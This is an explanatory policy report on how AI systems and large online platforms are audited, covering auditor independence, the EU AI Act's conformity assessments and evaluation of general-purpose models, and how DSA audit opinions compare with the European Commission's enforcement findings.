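Accreditation sets a minimum level of skill. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. These systems consist largely of policies and procedures, so a certificate is little evidence of how a particular model behaves. The client also still chooses and pays the certifier. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors of frontier AI at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to audit, but certification did not prevent the problems with Gujarat's auditors.

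Publishing audit reports lets outsiders spot weak work and compare auditors. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended that the law require companies to disclose the main findings of audits so that others can review them. They also recommended formally evaluating auditors, possibly with accreditation, and involving the people a system is most likely to harm. But if the evidence is confidential, readers of the published summary may not be able to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

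Liability gives auditors something to lose, but it can also deter them from difficult work. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors usually have far less money than the developers they examine. Auditors might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, or fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after an honest report. A narrow safe harbour, like the one for testers, could block a company's lawsuit over an honest adverse finding and still let people injured by a dangerous product sue an auditor who carelessly approved it.

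### Who audits the auditors?

All of these remedies work better if someone checks the audits. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, gave this job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can also punish audit firms. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure is still alarming after two decades of supervision, but it is known only because of the inspections.

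Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and withdraw accreditation or impose fines for serious violations. To keep companies or a single government from capturing it, they suggest mixed funding, many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments in appointing the board.

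In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards. Like Hartmann and colleagues, they worry that fixed standards go out of date, and they add that companies could keep citing old ones as proof of safety. Such a board could complement the inspectors but couldn't replace them, because auditors could still ignore the updated standards.

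Some auditors want regulation too. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules on who may do the outside audits promised under a White House accord, and says these would protect auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't." Gujarat's prices suggest the worry is justified. But established firms also benefit from rules that keep out new competitors, so legislators should ask for evidence that each requirement improves audits.

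### The case for letting companies pay

Company-paid auditing is common in finance, food safety, environmental protection and many other fields. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives this creates for auditors. The advantages of company-paid auditing are that the company that creates a risk bears the cost of checking it, and that auditing doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for public money. Auditors also sometimes deliver terrible news to the clients they depend on, as when EY finally refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts and the company collapsed.

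Strict independence rules could also leave too few people to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in safety evaluations of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Many experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. Recent employees could still contribute as specialists with a narrow task.

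Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client cause a similar problem. In other fields, regulators often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers would exceed both thresholds even if they all paid the same amount, because each would provide about 17% of its fees.

These are good arguments against excluding everyone with a connection to the industry or insisting on public funding, but weaker ones for letting a company choose its auditor. A company could pay a fixed fee into a pool, and a regulator could pick the auditor at random from those who are qualified and have no serious conflict of interest. If there were only two or three such auditors, this wouldn't achieve much, but at least the company couldn't reward a lenient one with more work.

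Re-checks would also make good use of the scarce experts with no ties to the industry. In Gujarat, the engineers who re-measured pollution came from colleges that never audited the plants in the study, and they had to repeat only a fifth of the readings. An AI regulator could let less independent auditors do most of the routine work, as long as those auditors knew that a more independent team might repeat any part of it.

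## What auditing does the EU AI Act require, and how much of it applies?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets most companies assess their own products, so the question of who should choose the auditor mostly doesn't arise. The Act bans a few uses of AI, barely regulates most systems, and puts its detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider usually carries out this "conformity assessment" without any outsider taking part.

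### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission chose this approach when it proposed the Act in April 2021. As Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and providers were best placed to intervene early in a system's design. Safety law already often required outside checks on products such as medical devices and toys, so the AI inside them would go through the same checks.

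Mökander and colleagues read the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide ecosystem of AI auditing, "albeit in other words". National authorities would approve notified bodies, which would assess some of the products. Providers would monitor their systems after sale, a European board would coordinate the national authorities, and a public database would list the systems. They conceded that the trained people and tested methods this required did not exist yet. They also wanted stronger safeguards around self-assessment and less vague criteria. For instance, the proposal required training data to be "free of errors", a standard that hardly any dataset meets. The final Act asks for this only "to the best extent possible". Providers can meet that requirement, but assessors still have no definite limit for how many errors are acceptable.

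Hartmann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards's objection that self-assessment and monitoring by the provider aren't sufficient oversight. They agree, and deny that the Act creates an audit ecosystem at all. They doubt that a company will search hard for evidence that its own product is illegal, and expect few companies to bring in an outside assessor voluntarily. They also distrust the technical standards meant to make the Act's requirements concrete. A standard on something like fairness involves ethical choices, but industry has a lot of influence in the bodies that write standards and civil society has little.

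The two sides disagree partly about what "auditing" means. Mökander and colleagues count any structured check against a norm, even one a company performs on itself. Hartmann and colleagues seem right that much of what the Act prescribes may not qualify if an audit must be done by people who didn't build the system, because the self-assessment procedure doesn't stop engineers from assessing a product they built.

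The Commission's reasons still had some merit. Almost nobody was qualified to assess high-risk systems, so requiring outside assessment of all of them would have left providers with long queues or careless assessors. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more kinds of system without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

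### Who has to assess what

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with the changes marked. Article 43 decides who assesses a high-risk system:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits and the other uses listed in Annex III, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
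| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a public authority if the customer is, for example, the police | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products listed in Annex I | Whoever the law on that product names | 2 August 2028 |

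The invented lender's scoring tool falls in the first row, so the lender or its vendor would assess it without any outsider.

For the products in the last row, the AI requirements become part of the ordinary safety assessment. The amendments clarify that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If product law lets a manufacturer assess itself only if it follows certain standards, the manufacturer must also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements. The Commission can also exempt products from some of the AI Act's requirements if their own safety laws give at least equal protection.

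### A CV-screening tool

A vendor that sells a tool for ranking CVs has to prepare technical documentation, because the Act lists AI for filtering job applications as high-risk. The documentation covers the tool's general logic, the main design choices, where the training data came from, and how accurate the tool is for the groups of people whose CVs it will rank. It also includes dated and signed test reports, with the measures the vendor used to look for discriminatory effects.

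The vendor then makes the three checks in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system (its internal procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act's requirements. It examines the documentation to decide whether the tool complies. It also checks that the way it develops and monitors the tool matches the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers the tool in a public EU database.

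The vendor has to keep its test reports even if they show an impact ratio of 0.70, but the Act sets no minimum ratio. The vendor only has to explain why its performance measures are appropriate, so it picks the criterion, runs the test and decides whether the tool passed. Discrimination law still applies, but a court could learn little from a signed declaration of conformity about whether the tool discriminates.

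The public can see the declaration and the instructions for use in the database, but not the test results. The vendor could voluntarily hire an outside auditor, though the Act may make this difficult. Since the amendments, vendors and employers may use data on characteristics such as ethnicity and health where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data, which, read literally, would exclude an outside auditor.

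Some vendors will avoid the assessment by concluding that their product isn't high-risk. A tool that only copies CVs into a standard form might be exempt, but one that ranks people would not be, because the exemption excludes systems that profile individuals. A vendor that claims the exemption has to register the product, but the amendments removed the duty to include a short summary of its reasons in the database. Without those reasons, outsiders will find it harder to spot doubtful claims and report them to national authorities, which can re-examine a claim and fine a vendor that misclassified its product to escape the rules.

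### A face recognition system

A company that sells face recognition for picking people out of a crowd must use an outside assessor unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission may issue in their place. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply, but only with the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one such standard for the Act, on quality management. It covers how a provider runs its organisation, not how accurate a system must be or how people should oversee it.

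If the duties applied today, the company would therefore need a notified body. Once standards exist for the remaining requirements, it can follow them and assess itself instead. Publishing the missing standards will probably reduce the number of compulsory outside assessments, even though it will give assessors clearer criteria.

Under Annex VII, the company picks a notified body and declares that it hasn't applied to another one. Notified bodies must inform one another when they refuse a certificate. These rules make it harder for a company to apply to several notified bodies until one approves, but it could still sound out several informally before it applies.

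The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It gets full access to the data the company used to train and test the system where its task requires this. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the company's. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and given reasons for its request.

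This order suits protecting trade secrets better than finding hidden faults. An assessor might need the parameters to discover a secret trigger that makes the system ignore a particular face, but would first have to explain why other methods were insufficient, which is difficult when nobody has noticed a fault. A notified body that lacks the skill for such work can subcontract it only if the company agrees.

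A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and one for AI in an Annex I product up to five. Both can be renewed after a reassessment. Between assessments, the company must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. The notified body must also carry out "periodic audits" of the quality management system, during which it may test the product again. Mökander and colleagues complained in 2021 that the proposal didn't specify how often these audits should happen, and Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act still doesn't. Annex VII also doesn't require unannounced visits, although the EU began requiring them for medical devices after the PIP scandal.

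Notified bodies face stricter supervision rules than many private auditors. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a notified body's approval and can have wrongly issued certificates cancelled, and the Commission can step in if a country doesn't act. The maximum fine for a notified body that breaks its main duties is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and is far larger than EY's fine over Wirecard.

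If the company sells to police, immigration or asylum authorities, the national market surveillance authority, usually a data protection authority in these cases, takes the place of the notified body. The Act appears to settle only who does the outside assessment when there is one, leaving self-assessment open to a company that has applied the standards. Hartmann and colleagues, however, conclude that outside assessment is compulsory for such systems. The same authority also oversees the market afterwards, so it may have to find fault with a system it approved. The public can't easily help, because systems for law enforcement and border control go into a closed section of the database.

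The company may not get to choose its assessor if it built the face recognition system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. In those cases, the Commission's AI Office is normally responsible for any compulsory outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly. This partly resembles the Gujarat experiment, but without its central pool of money or its re-checks.

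### After the product is on sale

A conformity assessment evaluates a product before its first customers use it, so the Act also requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

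The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool would count. But the provider has to find out about the discrimination first, and the employers hold the records of who applied and whom they hired. The Act says only that employers "may" provide data for the provider's monitoring.

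Market surveillance authorities are entitled to full access to a system's documentation and the data used to develop it, where they need it for their work. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. EU product law also lets them inspect premises unannounced and obtain products under a false identity. Undercover purchases could be particularly useful against a provider that would give a known auditor special treatment.

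An authority that finds a violation can order the vendor to fix the tool or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. Fines for breaking a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The authority can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

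The authority could use these powers to act on an audit finding, but it needs a reason to investigate. The vendor doesn't have to submit its test reports, and submits a copy of its declaration only on request. Anyone can file a complaint, and people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the employer or lender to explain the system's role in the decision. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know that an algorithm ranked her CV is unlikely to do either.

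### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. The commitment to use them comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

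Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before its release, with two exceptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model the company has already assessed. The new model must not be noticeably more capable than the earlier one or bring new kinds of risk. This exception should rarely apply to a new flagship model, since companies release those because they are more capable. However, the company makes the comparison itself.

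The other exception applies if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, but failed to appoint any. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. But a company could also fail to find any because it offered too little money, time or access, so the Commission should ask to see the offer before accepting that the exception applies.

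The Code also commits signatories to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing users' data. Researchers have asked for this kind of safe harbour, but the Code's version is narrow and binds only companies that signed.

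Outside evaluation under the Code is narrower than an audit. The evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, but they don't judge whether the company has kept its other promises, such as protecting the model from theft or reporting incidents.

The Commission can investigate those questions itself. Article 91 lets it request documents and information, and Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient to establish whether the company complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic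 risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

Article 92 therefore provides for an independent examination that the developer neither commissions nor controls. But the Commission is not obliged to use this power, so a model may go through its whole commercial life without such an evaluation.

### How much applies in December 2026?

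The EU AI Act does not yet require any company to put a high-risk AI system through a conformity assessment. The original Act would have required this for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

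According to the Regulation's preamble, late standards and the slow creation of national systems for governance and conformity assessment had made compliance harder than expected. Member states were largely responsible for the delay in setting up the national systems. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that the Commission's list included only 8 of the 27 contact points in March 2026.

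The articles on how to carry out a conformity assessment have applied since August 2026, along with the powers of market surveillance authorities. Because of the postponement, the requirements that an assessment would check and the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet. A provider can practise the procedure, but no authority can penalise it for skipping the assessment.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through Article 92, since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to ensure that models on the market before August 2025 comply. This is the part of the Act's auditing that has legal force today, and it depends on the Commission deciding to act or on companies following a voluntary code.

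Notified bodies also need time to prepare. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law, bodies already approved to assess products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The amendments let them submit a single application covering both the AI Act and the product law, which should save some time.

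Many high-risk systems will remain exempt after December 2027, because the Act covers those already on the market before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could keep selling it without an assessment until it makes such a change. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed.

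There is a reasonable case for the delay. Without standards, a company may spend a lot of money on the wrong evidence of compliance, and a notified body may reach arbitrary decisions. But the standards will mostly help companies that assess themselves, and those companies could already have been documenting their data and testing for bias. A better compromise might have been to postpone only the formal assessment and require the documentation on time, so that authorities had something to inspect.

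### Questions about more than one product

The Act's assessments cover one product at a time, so they would miss systemic failures. In the earlier example of three hiring tools, each vendor could truthfully document equal error rates, but the documentation would not reveal the people whom all three tools reject.

Some provisions come close to covering cases where several AI systems reject the same person. Post-market monitoring must, where relevant, analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems, but three employers' hiring tools can all reject the same person without interacting. National authorities and the Commission can also jointly investigate a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two countries. That category could be hiring tools, but investigators would still need employers' records showing how different tools treated the same applicant, and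 the Act doesn't require anyone to collect or match these records.

If investigators found such a pattern, their best tool would probably be the power to act against compliant but harmful systems. They would have to show that a particular system threatened fundamental rights, and each vendor would argue that the harm came from the combination of systems. An order requiring all three vendors to have people review certain rejections might survive that argument, but no court has tested such an order.

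Shared components are also hard to trace. A provider's technical documentation has to describe any pre-trained model the provider used, and an authority investigating one product can ask the AI Office for help getting information about the underlying general-purpose model. This works well for tracing a fault from a product back to its source, but the public database is little use for finding every product built on a faulty model, because its required entries don't include the underlying model. Adding the model's name and version to each entry would be an easy improvement.

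The Act also gives affected people no part in the assessment. They can complain or ask for an explanation after a decision has gone against them, but providers don't have to consult job applicants or borrowers about what to test. Researchers can't easily make up for this, because they have no right of access to high-risk systems comparable to their right of access to platform data.

### Should the EU require accredited audits of general-purpose models?

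*A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* (2025) proposes phasing in a system in which accredited auditors examine general-purpose models. This could fix several weaknesses in the current arrangement. Developers that rejected the Code would also be audited, and companies could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by failing to find an evaluator. The Commission would receive regular evidence without first having to suspect a problem. Auditing a few widely used models would also help with components that many AI systems share.

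Phasing in audits suits a field with few qualified auditors. The EU could start by asking limited questions about the most capable models, then require deeper access and broader conclusions as auditors gained experience. But each phase would need its own standards, approved auditors and working authorities, and delays in the same kind of preparation have just postponed the high-risk rules by at least a year. A developer that disliked the next phase could argue, perhaps correctly, that Europe wasn't ready for it.

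Accreditation would also solve only part of the trust problem, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. The EU would do better to combine accreditation with having the AI Office assign auditors, as it already plans to do for some biometric systems, and having a second team repeat part of the work.

A regular audit duty would probably need new legislation, because the Commission can use Article 92 only to fill gaps in its information or to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, though, it can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it could publish as much as confidentiality allows about what access the experts had, how long they took and what they couldn't establish. Lawmakers could set the phases better after a few such evaluations than by drawing up a timetable in advance.

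## What have compulsory audits of large online platforms shown?

Companies covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are already publishing their third round of compulsory audits, while the AI Act's compulsory assessments are at least a year away. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These services use AI to decide what people see, so their audits are a useful test of whether a regulator can rely on auditors the companies hire.

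### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with dozens of duties, from providing a contact point to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or children. Deloitte notes that the Commission's rules for the audits require reasonable rather than limited assurance.

The company chooses the auditor, within limits that Tremau's *The DSA Audits* summarises. The auditor can't have sold the company non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. This doesn't appear to exclude the firm that audits the company's accounts, since that work is auditing. An auditor can stay for up to ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat.

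The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and answer the auditor's questions. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor recommends specific changes, and the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential information.

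### Why systemic risks are harder to audit than contact points

An auditor can check a platform's contact point by finding it on the website and sending a message. The duty on systemic risks is much less definite. The Act, as quoted by Peers, requires companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the risks their services create, and they must then take reasonable measures against them. It doesn't say how much risk is acceptable or how thorough a diligent assessment has to be, so an accountant might doubt that the duty gives auditors any usable criteria.

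KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that auditors judged clear duties differently from vague ones in 2025. KPMG sells these audits, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give authorities a contact point | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
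| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most willing to fail platforms on the duty to notify people who had reported illegal content. That duty is fairly precise, and an auditor can count late or missing notices. Auditors mostly passed platforms on systemic risks and suggested improvements, probably more because they lacked a standard than because the platforms managed those risks well.

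Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that most auditors checked whether a company had followed a procedure for assessing its risks, rather than whether it had identified the right risks. For example, the accounting firm EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score each risk, but Holznagel saw no sign that EY questioned them or formed its own view of the risks.

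Many of the benchmarks came from the companies. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY audited Facebook against the wording of the Act and, where available, Meta's own definitions. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's suspensions started with a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. Holznagel objects that such an audit measures compliance with the company's reading of the law rather than with the law itself. The same objection would apply if the invented lender's auditor accepted the lender's policy of tolerating any ratio above 0.65.

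If every auditor interpreted the Act independently, similar platforms might get different verdicts. Holznagel accepts this and thinks competing interpretations would help clarify what the Act requires. The consultancy FTI, which audited X in 2024, showed that an auditor can at least be specific. It ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and disclosed the benchmark it used.

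### Three rounds of results

The big accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn and Booking.com. For the other two audits, X hired FTI and Wikipedia hired the smaller firm Holistic AI, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

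| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 16 or 18 | 19 |

The figures for 2024 differ because KPMG's analysis implies 16 negative reports, whereas Compact's *From regulation to reality*, also by KPMG staff, counts 18.

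The poor overall opinions reveal little, because failing a single duty is normally enough to make one negative. Google (2024) lists about 65 duties in YouTube's audit. A platform with an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have a 98% chance of failing at least one. EY also used "negative" for partial compliance, so a platform that met most of a duty could still fail it.

The improvement between the two years is also less certain than it looks. The percentages for single duties leave out those on which the auditor gave no opinion, so a platform's record improves if the auditor gives no opinion on a duty it previously failed. Auditors may also have changed their approach. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 and the highest share of any service in 2025, but it kept the same auditor, and it seems unlikely that the site got so much worse in a year. Some problems also grew, with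 negative opinions on notifying people who report illegal content rising from 15% to 43%.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that companies started publishing the 2026 round of reports in late November and that some were still missing on 1 December. Nobody appears to have counted this year's audit opinions yet. Scott and Jahangir also report that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Auditors therefore have a more definite criterion for that duty than in the first two rounds.

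### What auditors declined to judge

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties in 2024, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. Both firms said this was because the Commission was already investigating compliance with those duties and might have important evidence they hadn't seen.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the big accounting firms. He suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

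The firms' argument is weak, because a regulator might always have evidence that an auditor lacks, and an opinion can state what evidence it covers. Article 37 does let auditors explain why they couldn't reach an opinion, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. The Commission needs an audit less when it is already investigating, but its investigations of X and AliExpress took two years or more to reach a fine, and in the meantime the public had no verdict on some of the most important duties.

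The big firms also avoided judging algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. EY did inspect documents and code to check that YouTube had correctly described the main factors in its recommendations, which is useful but doesn't show whether the recommendations harm anyone.

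FTI ignored the industry's guidance and gave X negative opinions on parts of its risk assessment and its measures to reduce risks. X told FTI it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but couldn't produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this only as a way of reducing risk, although leaving the posts up could also create risk.

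X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, partly because the Commission's investigation might reach different conclusions. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. In 2025 BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation, and all its opinions on X's other duties were positive or positive with comments. X's switch shows that a company can replace an unwelcome auditor after one year without breaking the independence rules, although companies can also have ordinary reasons for changing auditors, and some EU rules require it.

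### How the audits compare with the Commission's findings

The European Commission last updated its list of enforcement actions on 6 November 2026. The table lists some of these actions alongside the auditors' opinions on the same duties, and also includes a finding against Meta from 3 December.

| Platform and duty | Auditor's opinion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X: public archive of advertisements | Positive (FTI, August 2024) | Provisional breach, July 2024; fine, December 2025 |
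| X: systemic risks | Partly negative (FTI, August 2024); none (BDO, 2025) | None so far |
| AliExpress: systemic risks | None (KPMG, 2024) | Provisional breach, June 2025; fine, July 2026 |
| Facebook: systemic risks | None (EY, 2024) | Provisional breach over scam advertisements, December 2026 |
| Pornhub: protection of minors | Negative (FTI, 2025 and 2026) | Provisional breach, March 2026 |
| Stripchat: protection of minors | Positive (2025) | Provisional breach, March 2026 |

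X's advertising archive is the most revealing case, because a US House committee released the Commission's full decision in January 2026. The Commission had provisionally found the archive in breach six weeks before FTI finished its audit. FTI still gave the archive a positive conclusion, which X later cited in its defence.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejected that defence because the Commission doesn't have to accept an audit "at face-value". FTI had passed the archive, but the decision used FTI's observations, which included evidence of a breach. FTI had recorded that it couldn't get the archive's legally required API to work, and that the average user would find the search results too hard to handle.

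The Commission relied mainly on other evidence. Its own tests showed that X made users wait 200 seconds for search results it could deliver in 15. An outside researcher looked for 250 advertisements shown to French users in the archive and found only 58% of them. The archive's failings were one of the three breaches behind X's €120 million fine. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that researchers with no access to confidential information could have reproduced most of the findings. FTI had far better access, so lack of information doesn't explain its verdict.

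FTI gave negative opinions on X's systemic risks, and X refused to fix the problem FTI found. The Commission has been investigating X's duties on those risks since December 2023, but almost three years later its list shows no finding on them, and X has so far faced no penalty for the problem.

The Commission opened an investigation into AliExpress in March 2024, and KPMG gave no audit opinion that year on the duties under investigation. The Commission later fined the company €550 million for failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products on its site. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), one fault was that AliExpress hadn't realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. An auditor with access to the company's staffing records could have checked this without interpreting any difficult law.

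The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers both Facebook and Instagram. The evidence it lists includes public sources, complaints from three national regulators and Meta's answers to questions, but it doesn't mention audits. The Commission observed that the risk of scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. EY could have compared at least the first two assessments in the same way, but it had declined to judge the relevant duty.

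The audits of the two pornography sites, Pornhub and Stripchat, show how unreliable a single audit opinion can be. The Commission opened investigations into both sites in May 2025 over the protection of minors and provisionally found both in breach in March 2026. Pornhub's auditor had already failed it on this duty, but Stripchat's auditor had given it the only fully positive report of 2025. Pornhub still refuses to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. The auditor FTI rejected that argument and failed Pornhub again in 2026.

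Stripchat and Snapchat were the only platforms to receive an overall audit opinion better than negative in 2025. The Commission opened proceedings against Snapchat on the same day it announced its findings against Stripchat. Opening proceedings doesn't prove a breach, but the Commission clearly didn't treat a better audit opinion as a reason not to act against a platform.

Courts can also disagree with an auditor. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to the profiled feed, but Holznagel notes that EY didn't raise this as a problem in 2024. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court and won a ruling that forced the company to change both apps in the Netherlands.

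Most of these findings are provisional and companies can challenge the final ones, so they don't show that the Commission was right whenever it disagreed with the auditors. In every case in the table, the Commission had opened its investigation before the audit became public, so there is no sign that a published audit prompted it to act. KPMG attributes the Commission's first 15 investigations to the Commission's own requests for information. Outsiders rarely learn what role an audit played later in an investigation, because the Commission keeps most of its evidence secret.

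### A market for the big firms

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) predicted some of these problems in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, which came out before the first reports. They argued that the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act would create a market suited to traditional auditing firms, which could standardise the work to fit their existing methods. They also warned that subcontracting, tight deadlines and the firms' other business interests might keep ambitious techniques from academic research out of the audits.

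The first two rounds of audits largely confirm this. Three firms got most of the work and shared a policy on when to withhold opinions. Tech Policy Press reports that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms. Deadlines were also tight. FTI Consulting had from 17 March to 26 August to audit all of X, according to its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024).

But hiring smaller firms wouldn't be enough. Holistic AI gave Wikipedia no negative opinions in 2024, and FTI passed X's advertising archive despite its own observations. The platform's power to choose its auditor matters more than the firm's size. If a regulator had assigned the auditors, X couldn't have replaced FTI after a critical report.

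### What regulators can still use

Zornetta (2026) argues for these audits by pointing to the transparency reports that platforms published before them. Nobody could verify those reports, and critics regarded them as public relations. An auditor with access to internal records can check whether the published numbers match the company's data. In 2025, auditors found duplicate entries in the records of content removals that some platforms send to the Commission's public database, as well as missing entries, which outsiders would struggle to find.

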